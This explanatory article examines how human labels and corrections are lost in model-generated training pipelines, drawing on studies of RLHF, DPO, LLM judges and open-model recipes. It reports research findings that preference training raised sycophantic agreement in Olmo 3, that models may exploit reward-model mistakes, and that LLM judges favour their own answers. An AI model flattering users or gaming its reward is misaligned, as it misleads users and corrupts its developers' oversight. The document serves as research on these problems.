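# Preserving human labels and feedback when training data is generated by models

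## What is the human part of a model-generated dataset?

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large number of texts. For early systems, people wrote nearly all of those texts and also judged which of a model's answers were good. Developers now use other models for much of this work, including writing new examples, rewriting old ones, attaching labels and filtering out examples that look poor. Training data is called synthetic when its text, labels or both come from a model.

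A model-generated dataset still contains human judgement, but it is hard to identify. The human signal is the information that comes from people's own labels, corrections, preferences or writing. In a row with a question typed by a customer, an answer written by a model and a verdict from a paid annotator, the human signal is the question and the verdict. The next row may look the same but contain no human signal, because one model wrote the question and another gave the verdict.

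### Kinds of human input

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes from scratch for the model to imitate. Demonstrations are slow to produce. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) cites a figure of about 15 minutes per answer for one set of long factual questions. A class label takes far less effort because the annotator only picks a category from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "not toxic".

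To record a preference, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The two answers and the mark make a preference pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the example of a prompt asking who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Models wrote both answers, so the person contributed only the choice between them. Lambert (2025), in a book also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current edition September 2026), points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly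 reduce this to better or worse before training, which loses some of the human signal even before a model replaces any human input.

A written correction gives more information than a score. It may be a comment in prose or a small edit such as "replace X by Y", which *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback on generated text, lists as a post-edition. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds for NVIDIA, because a low score for factual correctness does not show where the mistake is, which is a problem when an answer runs to thousands of words. Annotators wrote two to ten sentences on how helpful a model's answer was, and a separate pool of annotators then used those comments to edit answers. The cleaned dataset has comments on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

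The easiest human input to collect is the thumbs up or thumbs down that many chat products place under an answer. Lambert describes it as one of the most common ways to collect feedback on models in use. It comes from real users asking their own questions, but they have no second answer to compare with and usually don't give a reason.

### The training stages that use them

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment from a huge body of text. The human inputs described above mostly come after this stage.

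In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of prompts and answers and learns to reproduce the answers. An answer can be a demonstration, a corrected answer that a developer has put in the answer field, or a class label. The method needs good answers, but Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

Reward modelling makes use of the comparisons. A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs until it can give any answer a score, r. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

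P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these predictions, so only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful.

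Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its fine-tuned starting point, because otherwise it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. For each preference pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model.

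None of these calculations has a term for who wrote the answer or who made the choice. A developer can replace a person's preference with AI feedback, a preference label from a model, without changing the training code. The model that supplies these labels is called an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to label, score or compare answers.

### Why developers generate data with models

Cost is the obvious reason. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback, estimated that a preference label cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a person. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts a human preference example at roughly $1.30 and a synthetic one, including the conversation itself, at one to two cents. Lambert gives $1 to more than $10 for a human preference in 2026, and less than a cent for AI feedback. These estimates are for somewhat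 different jobs, and the 2023 human figure was only calculated from a price list, but the gap has clearly grown from about tenfold to a hundredfold or more.

Speed and coverage matter too, and the best account of them is in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025). Between May and August 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 practitioners who build generative AI and 10 experts in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States. They call a model that produces data for training or testing another model an auxiliary model. One practitioner's organisation had dozens of teams evaluating models every week, on a schedule that human reviewers could not have met. Another compared automated attacks on a model with hiring security experts, who might spend 45 minutes on a single test case. Others generated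 legal documents or medical records because privacy rules prevented them from using real ones. One company had to delete feedback from real customers after 30 days but could keep a synthetic version. Coverage was the least reliable of these benefits in practice. Many practitioners found that auxiliary models described small social groups badly, and one likened the results to caricature.

Lambert judges that strong models now write better answers for fine-tuning than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He finds the evidence on preference data more mixed, since academic work reports comparable results from AI feedback while leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two at equal budgets, training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human or synthetic preference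 data and measuring how often each model's answers beat reference answers. On helpfulness, synthetic data matched or beat every human source at each budget up to $1,000, which buys 769 human examples or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. Human data overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and then for only two of the three models. On summarisation, it never caught up. The experiment used small models throughout, and an LLM judge decided the wins, although in a sample of 50 comparisons per task it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

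Data of human origin can also be poor. Wang and colleagues found early on that many editors ignored the comments they were supposed to follow and made whatever changes they thought were needed. Those bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting is easier than writing. In the equal-budget experiment, one human source took its preferences from Reddit comment scores, and models trained on it were worse than untrained ones. Human errors do differ in kind from model errors, however. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but much bias. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out over many rows, whereas a model may repeat the same mistake in all of them.

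Kapania and colleagues cite research inside Google on a shift from human-labelled "golden" datasets to model-generated "silver" ones. A gold label, in this sense, is one that a person gave or verified under a stated protocol. A silver label comes from a model, often guided by gold labels.

### Four relations between a human label and a generated example

In an invented case, a customer asks a shop's support model how long refunds take, and the model answers 5 days. A reviewer who knows the shop's policy corrects this to 14 days. Months later, the developers want a friendlier tone and have a newer model rewrite every answer in the dataset. This is called regeneration, which means that a model's new output replaces or rewrites existing training examples. Whether the reviewer's correction survives depends on how the pipeline connects it to the new answer.

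The pipeline can keep the human correction unchanged beside the generated answer. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, 2023) did this with summaries, training on both the edited version and the model's own version. This preserves the correction, but synthetic examples may still far outnumber human ones. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that a developer who spends 90% of a budget on human examples and 10% on synthetic ones ends up with about 14 synthetic examples for every human one. When they trained on mixtures with 95% to 99% of the budget spent on human examples, the result was nearly always worse than training on the better of the two sources alone.

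The rewriting model can instead receive the correction, that refunds take 14 days, as an instruction along with the old text. The editing model of Wang and colleagues works this way, taking a prompt, an answer and a set of comments and producing a revised answer. The model may ignore the correction, however, and it may be unclear afterwards whether it did. The NVIDIA team had this difficulty even with human editors. They had not recorded which comments each editor used, so they had a model infer it from the editor's summary of changes.

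A third possibility is to use the correction as a test. The newer model writes several versions, and a check discards any that does not state 14 days. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a synthetic data framework, recommends the general practice of generating more candidates than needed and keeping those that pass. The human signal is then in which versions are kept. Someone who sees only the surviving rows cannot tell what the test was or how many candidates failed it. This is one reason the paper considers dropped examples and validation scores often as useful as the final record.

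Finally, the new answer can overwrite the correction. In the refund case the newer model's instructions concern tone, and the dataset goes through these states:

| Step | Answer in the dataset | Source of the stated time | What remains of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The support model answers | "Refunds take 5 days." | Model | There is none yet |
| The reviewer corrects it | "Refunds take 14 days." | Reviewer | All of it |
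| The newer model rewrites it | "You'll have your refund in about a week." | Model | Nothing |

The last row looks normal because its sentence is polite and grammatical, its format is right, no field is empty, and a week is a believable time for a refund. It is even a little harder to fault than the original error, since "about" makes the figure approximate. But the new figure differs by two days from the model's mistake and by seven from the reviewer's correction.

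Labels left over from before the rewrite can make the problem worse. If the reviewer's work had also set a field to "reviewed", that label would now be attached to a sentence no reviewer has read. Or suppose the developers had stored a preference pair, with "14 days" as the preferred answer and "5 days" as the rejected one. If the rewrite changes only the preferred answer, DPO will train the model to favour "about a week" over "5 days", although no person made that choice. Developers can recover the 14 through provenance, the record of who or what produced a piece of data, from which inputs and when.

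### What practitioners check

Someone might still notice the refund row by reading it. Most of the practitioners who spoke to Kapania and colleagues validated synthetic data this way, which they called "spot-checking" and "eyeballing". One described scrolling through a new dataset and asking whether it made sense and followed the instructions. This method catches gross failures. The same person had asked for test prompts reflecting a range of social identities, found that all the responses were about tacos, and traced the fault to a single example about Mexican food in the model's instructions. The refund row is harder to catch because it makes sense and follows the instruction to be friendlier, so only a reader who knows the shop's policy would notice the problem.

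Stricter checks were rare. A few teams ran small studies with doctors or other specialists, or trained a model on a small synthetic set to see whether it helped. One team treated data as high quality if the auxiliary model's own confidence score was above 90%, but admitted that this was circular. More fundamentally, practitioners could not easily say what good synthetic data would be, especially for tasks with no real data for comparison. Some also used the same or similar models to generate test data and to score the answers, which could hide errors shared by both steps. Participants disagreed about whether repeated use of synthetic data would lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity over successive rounds of training.

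Several participants did not at first think of a model's scores as synthetic data, or as data at all. A team with that view could replace its human labels with scores from a model judge and still describe its dataset as human. The interviews cannot show how common this is, because the sample is small, all the practitioners worked in the United States, and they described habits from 2024, when many of them used GPT-4. However, the pressures they reported had little to do with any particular model. Deadlines delayed validation, and one practitioner described several failed attempts to improve documentation. Others felt that the code or the prompts were enough documentation. In the refund case, the prompt would record a request for a friendlier tone but not the number 14.

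## At which steps of a training pipeline are human labels replaced?

The correction in the refund case disappeared in a single step, when a newer model rewrote the answer. A full training pipeline has many such steps, and Kapania and colleagues found models used in nearly all of them. A model may rewrite text that a person wrote, write a new answer to a person's question, or judge answers in place of an annotator. Human input can also be lost without a model, when whoever compiles a dataset merges several annotators' votes into one label or leaves out columns while converting files to a common format. Even a label that is kept through all these steps can have little effect, depending on the order of the training stages.

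### Rewriting human text

Developers rewrite text to fix its grammar, tone or format, and they usually expect the meaning to stay the same. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using essays from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. For those essays, 86 university students had argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of instruction ranging from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

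The study compared the drafts' meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in one shared direction, into a region where no student's essay lay. The models also changed the vocabulary more. On a measure that is 0 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, the least intrusive model, averaged 0.476 for general revisions, and many of GPT-5-mini's revisions scored above 0.7. Asking for minimal edits did not prevent these larger changes. The models still removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, while the students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

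A model can change a writer's judgement while editing for grammar. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". The edited sentence still concludes that America is not ready, so its reason contradicts its conclusion.

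The distances probably overstate the change in meaning, because embeddings also respond to style. The human comparison is also demanding, because the students were revising their own work and knew what they had meant. A hired copy-editor might have changed more. Even so, the models were given an expert's comments and still made changes nobody had asked for. Any pipeline that passes human corrections to a rewriting model as instructions may have the same problem.

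Writers may not object to such changes. In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. The 27 who had it write much of their text produced neutral essays 68.9% more often than the control group, which had no model. They found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. The other 28, who used the model lightly or not at all, wrote essays much like those of the control group. Because participants chose how heavily to use the model, part of the difference between heavy users and the control group may come from the people themselves.

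In other cases, developers keep the human text and add model text to it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes doing this with scientific papers used for training on long documents. An older model, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, wrote exercises about each paper, in forms such as a school quiz or a dinner-party conversation, and the developers inserted them at random points in the text. Papers with these insertions make up about 16% of the 50-billion-token mix used to train the smaller model at this stage (a token is a word or word fragment).

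### Regenerating the answers to human prompts

Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.27 million examples. The developers took the prompts from existing datasets and nearly all the answers from models. Three of the sources, which together make up about 8% of the set, contain prompts from ordinary people: 83,054 examples from WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot), 6,800 from OpenAssistant and 98,597 from the multilingual Aya collection. For all three, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, wrote both the reasoning and the answer.

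For WildChat, this replaced one model's answers with another's. In OpenAssistant and Aya, volunteers had written the answers as well as the questions, so about 105,000 examples now have a human prompt without its original human answer. The answers were replaced because a model that reasons at length needs examples of long reasoning, which people seldom write down.

The largest source of mathematics examples repeats each problem 16 times. Its 752,997 examples therefore cover only about 47,000 problems but make up a third of the fine-tuning set, so any mistake or habit of the model that solved them can appear many times.

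The developers then removed answers that mentioned other model developers, presumably so that Olmo would not claim to be another company's product. This also removed one of the few signs of which model had written the text. They also filtered out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, which suggests that they expected a generating model to pass on its values along with its answers.

### Relabelling by a model

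*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), from Anthropic, introduced the best-known early method for replacing human preferences. People wrote a short list of principles. A model used these to criticise and revise its own answers to harmful requests, and the developers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human preferences about harmlessness. People therefore still influenced harmlessness, but by writing general rules rather than judging individual answers. The developers kept human preferences about helpfulness.

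In *UltraFeedback*, Cui and colleagues (2024) relied entirely on a model to compare answers. They collected about 64,000 prompts, obtained four answers to each from a pool of models, and had GPT-4 score the answers on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Developers can turn these scores into preference pairs.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes training a reward model on 10,000 human-annotated examples. The developers wanted a wider range of prompts and better answers than those examples contained, so they had several of their own models write new answers and used the reward model to rank them. The annotators influenced the resulting pairs only through the reward model.

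*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has three stages after pre-training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks at once, and RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses Nano's data for the RLHF stage. This data combines NVIDIA's human-annotated HelpSteer3 dataset, synthetic safety examples, and votes from users of a public site for comparing chatbots. The developers started with 140,000 votes and kept only those suited to commercial use. A generative reward model acts as the judge, writing out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes how such a model is trained. The model receives the annotation guidelines, predicts the preference ranking and helpfulness scores, and is rewarded based on its predictions.

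During RLHF, this reward model compares every pair of answers that the language model writes to a prompt. Eight answers would give 28 comparisons, and no person would have seen any of them. The developers also adjust the rewards for length and add a bonus for concise answers, so part of the reward comes from their own rules. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists the reward model among its public releases, so outsiders can at least compare its outputs with people's judgments.

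Olmo 3 Think's developers built its preference data without a judge. They paired answers from two models of very different sizes, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and marked the larger model's answer as preferred. They call this delta learning, because the useful information is the difference in quality between the two answers. By itself, the rule selects the larger model's answer even when the smaller model happens to be right.

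DPO on preference pairs chosen by model size raised a development model's average over ten tests from 70.3 to 72.9, while further fine-tuning on the larger model's answers lowered it to 64.5. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went along with users' beliefs more than twice as often after DPO, although no annotator had marked such sycophantic agreement as desirable. The rate stayed high through the next training stage. It was higher after training only on pairs chosen by model size than after training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

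A model judge may also value different things from a person even when their scores are close. Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one human review and one that detection software attributed to a model. The average score was 4.43 from models and 4.13 from people, although the paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point. People were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while models were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. The detector can make mistakes, and another model sorted the comments into categories, but both kinds of reviewer read the same papers, so differences between papers cannot explain the result.

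| Recipe | What people supply | What models or rules supply | Human input left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Principles, helpfulness preferences, some prompts | Critiques, revisions, harmlessness preferences | Preferences about harmlessness |
| UltraFeedback | Some prompts | Answers and scores | Comparisons by people |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | 10,000 annotated examples, some prompts | New answers and their ranking | None from the annotated set, which trains the reward model |
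| *Olmo 3*, Think version | Chat prompts, some other problems | Answers, reasoning, preferences by model size | Volunteers' answers in OpenAssistant and Aya |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, RLHF stage | HelpSteer3 preferences, user votes | Safety examples, verdicts on new answers | Votes unsuitable for commercial use |

### Merging votes and dropping fields

Liu and colleagues note that annotators disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because they want different things. A majority vote treats all of this disagreement as error. Suppose that 60% of suitable annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The majority label is A about 65% of the time with three annotators and about 98% of the time with 101. Adding annotators reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but it also means that the preference of the 40% rarely appears in the labels.

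The loss carries over into the reward model. Under the formula in the previous section, a reward model trained on the individual votes would learn a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which reproduces the 60% preference. If the dataset contains only the label "A preferred", the model is trained as if A always wins, which pushes the difference upwards without limit unless other training examples or a penalty on large scores limit it.

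Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had three crowd workers check whether a text agreed with its source. They tried merging the votes by majority and by a strict rule, under which one objection marked the text as inconsistent. Both rules replace the three votes with a single 0 or 1 in the dataset. If each worker independently objects to a consistent text one time in five, the majority rule rejects 10% of consistent texts and the strict rule rejects 49%.

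Converting data between formats can remove more. DPO doesn't use an annotator's identity, written comments or strength of preference, so these are lost unless someone keeps the extra columns. The dataset's name may then be the main clue to its origin, and names can mislead. The *Olmo 3* table of fine-tuning data lists OpenAssistant with a reference to the original volunteer project. DeepSeek R1 wrote the new answers, but this is stated in the accompanying text, so anyone who copies only the table will lose it.

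Later users of a dataset have trouble even with simpler facts, such as its size. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 recipe, gives 150,000 preference pairs, while *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* gives 250,000 for just two of the three parts. The two papers may be describing different versions. Descriptions of who made the labels can also be inaccurate. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) say their preference-training methods use a "human annotated preference dataset" and then train on UltraFeedback, although they later acknowledge that such datasets are often synthetic.

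### Training order

Even if a human preference reaches the preference-training stage intact, it may not change what the model learned from model-written answers during fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues studied this with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tracked the models' answers to 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

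Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly reaching its peak within the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the most common stance in each dataset, though neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. Among the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

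The researchers then trained these models on preference data with three methods: DPO, SimPO (a variant that needs no frozen copy of the starting model) and PPO, the reinforcement-learning method common in RLHF. They used UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human preferences, and concluded that this stage rarely changes the stances set by fine-tuning. However, on climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27 with SimPO and 0.20 with PPO, but only 0.01 with DPO. The SimPO and PPO shifts are larger than the 0.15 shift that fine-tuning on Alpaca produced for immigration.

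Most changes were smaller, which the researchers attribute to the preferred and rejected answers usually taking the same stance and differing in style. When both answers express the same opinion, an annotator cannot reject it by choosing between them. To test this explanation, the researchers generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. The effect of a label therefore depended on the contrast within the pair, the algorithm and the model's earlier training.

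This makes the Olmo 3 result more surprising, because preference training there changed the rate of agreement even though the training data seemed unrelated to agreement. Some traits can still change after fine-tuning, and reading the preference pairs may not be enough to tell which ones will.

### When the human label is the mistake

A good argument for relabelling is that many human labels are wrong. Nahum and colleagues took 160 examples from each of four datasets in which earlier annotators had marked whether a text was factually consistent with a source. They combined the predictions of four models, each given four prompts. Where the combined prediction differed from the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing either answer, then discussed their differences.

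They found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. In one case, the source stated that Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text said that she was the nominee in 2016. The original label wrongly called the text inconsistent, and it doesn't need to be preserved just because a person assigned it.

The same figures show why a developer should not automatically replace human labels when the models disagree with them. The models disagreed with the original label on about 182 of the 640 examples, and the experts found the original label wrong in about 84 of them. Replacing every disputed label would have corrected those 84 but made about 98 correct labels wrong. But when the models' combined confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed human labels were wrong. In a training set, reversing only the labels that the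 models disputed with high confidence improved a smaller model's performance by up to 4%, and worked better than deleting those examples. Reversing randomly chosen labels did not produce a similar improvement.

The experts re-examined only examples where the models disagreed with the original label, so these error rates leave out mistakes shared by people and models, which stayed in the data. Every correction also moved a label towards the models' combined answer, so part of the reported rise in GPT-4's accuracy, from 73% to 83%, is a product of the method.

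The experts' disagreements suggest how to tell an error from a legitimate difference of opinion. Working separately, the experts agreed on 75.7% of 222 examples. After discussion they agreed on 93.2%, which reduced the number of disagreements from about 54 to about 15. If a disagreement ends when someone points to a line in the source or a rule in the guidelines, one of the labels was probably an error. If both people have seen the same evidence and still differ, the guidelines may be unclear or the question may have more than one reasonable answer, so the dataset should keep both labels. It should also keep the original independent votes, because people sometimes agree in discussion only out of deference.

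When a model disputes a label, a developer can show the annotator the relevant evidence without the model's answer and ask for a new judgement. The model's confidence cannot replace this step, because a model can state a refund time with high confidence without access to the shop's policy. Developers can also use a small set of verified labels to guide large-scale relabelling, as was done for the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models.

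### Human answers that stay in force as a test

Some pipelines let a model write nearly all the training data but use human answers to decide what to keep. In *STaR*, Zelikman and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers, and kept the reasoning only if it ended in the right answer. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then fine-tuned the model on the successful reasoning and repeated the process. The model never rewrote the known answers, so a fluent explanation of a wrong answer could not replace them.

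Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same idea without a fixed set of written solutions. The language model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. The program may compare a mathematical answer with a stored one, or run tests on code. This is the last stage of training for Olmo 3 Think, and its tasks cover mathematics, programming and following precise instructions. The stage also includes general chat, where an LLM judge gives the reward because there is no single right answer to check.

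A test reflects human judgment only to the extent that its source does. For part of Olmo 3's programming data, GPT-4.1 wrote the test cases used to filter another model's solutions. A test of the final answer can also pass faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer, which is a particular risk when the model has already seen the answer, as in STaR's second attempts. An LLM judge with no stored answer to compare against may reject the human correction itself.

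Training longer on tasks that a program can check may also lower performance on other tasks. The developers extended this stage for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think from 750 steps to 2,300. The model's score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition and from 47.6 to 68.1 on a test of following precise instructions. But its score on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

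A check that discards any refund answer without "14 days" in it works the same way. A reviewer's comment that an answer sounds cold is much harder to turn into a test, and a pipeline that checks only the number of days would not use it.

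## Why do automatic judges discard human corrections?

When no program can check an answer, developers often have an LLM judge choose between two versions of it. A model revises an existing answer, sometimes using a person's comment on what was wrong with it, and the version the judge prefers goes into the fine-tuning set. Developers building preference pairs keep both versions. If the judge wrongly rejects the version with the human correction, a fine-tuning set lacks that correction, but a preference set trains the model to avoid it.

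### Revising with and without feedback

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how often a judge makes this mistake. They started with answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash made four corrupted versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by swapping cause and effect, leaving out an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts deletes all of them. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short complaint about each error, in the style of a hurried user.

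The researchers also collected 1,000 real complaints from conversations with chatbots. They used a model to remove complaints that reflected only one user's wishes, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Just under half of the complaints remained.

Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B revised every answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the complaint and checked whether each revision had resolved it. It also compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

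Feedback clearly helped by the first measure. On the real cases, the larger model resolved 89% of the issues with feedback and 70% without it, while the smaller model resolved 53% and 26%. On the corrupted answers, the rates in the paper's tables are 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it for the larger model, and 80.8% and 49.2% for the smaller one. Even a bare complaint that the answer was wrong raised the rates by about 3 and 10 percentage points.

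In the direct comparison on real cases, however, the judge preferred the larger model's revision without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one with feedback 32.5% of the time. The smaller model's results were similar. This doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, since both revisions may have fixed the problem and the one without feedback may have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked separately at the real cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge chose that revision in 34.0% of these cases for the larger model and 54.0% for the smaller one. As numbers of cases, the results are:

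| Revising model | Cases where only the feedback revision worked | Judge chose it | Judge chose the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 73 | 135 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 274 | 148 | 111 | 15 |

### What a pipeline would lose

Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a tie as an error because only one of the two revisions had fixed the problem, but the effect of a tie in practice depends on the pipeline. Ties make little difference in a pipeline that keeps only the judge's winner. With Gemini 3 Flash, such a pipeline would lose 135 of the 215 corrections (63%) if it settled every tie in favour of the feedback revision, and 142 (66%) if it dropped tied cases. With Qwen3-8B, it would lose between 111 and 126 of the 274 (41% to 46%). If developers turned the untied cases into preference pairs, 65% of the Gemini pairs and 43% of the Qwen pairs would have reversed labels.

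The loss over all 1,000 cases is smaller, because in many of them both revisions work. If developers kept every feedback revision from the larger model, about 890 problems would be fixed. If they let the judge choose, between 750 and 780 would be fixed, not far above the 700 that the model fixed without feedback. For the smaller model, keeping every feedback revision would fix 530 problems and letting the judge choose would fix between 400 and 420, compared with 260 without feedback. The judge would therefore lose more than half of the benefit of feedback for the larger model and somewhat less than half for the smaller one.

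### Why the judge misses the fix

Random guessing cannot explain the 34%, since it would have been right about half the time. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also a strong one. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark that compares 21 judges, ranked it first on test conversations from each of two other models.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a model judges worst on the problems it could not have fixed without help. To test this, they took 574 corrupted answers that Qwen3-8B had fixed only with feedback, and had Gemini 3 Flash choose between Qwen3-8B's revisions with and without feedback. The revision made with feedback was therefore always the right choice. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the same corrupted answer without feedback itself, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

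The account also explains why judges did better on the smaller model's revisions, since problems that are too hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions of those 574 answers with 67.6% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Research on self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers, supports the same conclusion. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges favour their own wrong answers particularly on questions they are bad at answering, and that longer reasoning before the verdict reduces the problem. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. On a reading test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers an average 30% chance of being the better one and other models' wrong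 answers 6.5 points more, so it was judging badly on questions it could not answer rather than favouring itself. After this correction, about half of the earlier self-preference results the researchers re-examined were no longer statistically significant, although some models still favoured themselves.

A lack of ability can explain only part of this, because 72.2% is still far above 34%. The judge could also usually recognise the planted errors. When it compared o3's original answer with the corrupted copy, it chose the original 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of error. Even if all its mistakes had been on the 205 corrupted answers that Gemini 3 Flash could fix only with feedback, it would have been right on more than three-quarters of them. But when it compared two full revisions of those 205 answers, it was right on only 54.6%. Differences in style may distract the judge,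 because two revisions differ in many ways, while the original and its copy differed only in the error.

Another experiment in the paper supports this. The researchers took revisions that still contained the error and had Gemini 3 Flash revise them again, with or without feedback. They hoped to combine the general polish of the first revision with the specific fix. In the 123 cases where only the second revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose it 34.2% of the time.

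The judge also compared the revisions without the complaint, like a judge comparing refund answers without the reviewer's correction. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting again from the question alone. A reward model preferred the rewrite based on the complaint in 19% of cases when it scored the answers without the complaint, and in 48% when the complaint was included. A pipeline that already stores the correction can easily include it in the judge's input, and should have the judge check whether the new answer satisfies the correction before deciding which answer is better overall.

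### Weak points in the evidence

The figures for real cases depend on a doubtful measurement. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled which revisions had resolved the complaint, and those labels determined which 215 and 274 cases went into the comparison. The researchers checked the labels against human annotators using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for the corrupted answers but only 0.24 for 63 real samples. So in some of the 215 cases, both revisions may have fixed the problem, or neither, and the judge may not have made a mistake. The measurement also favors revisions made with feedback, because it is based on whether they did what the feedback requested.

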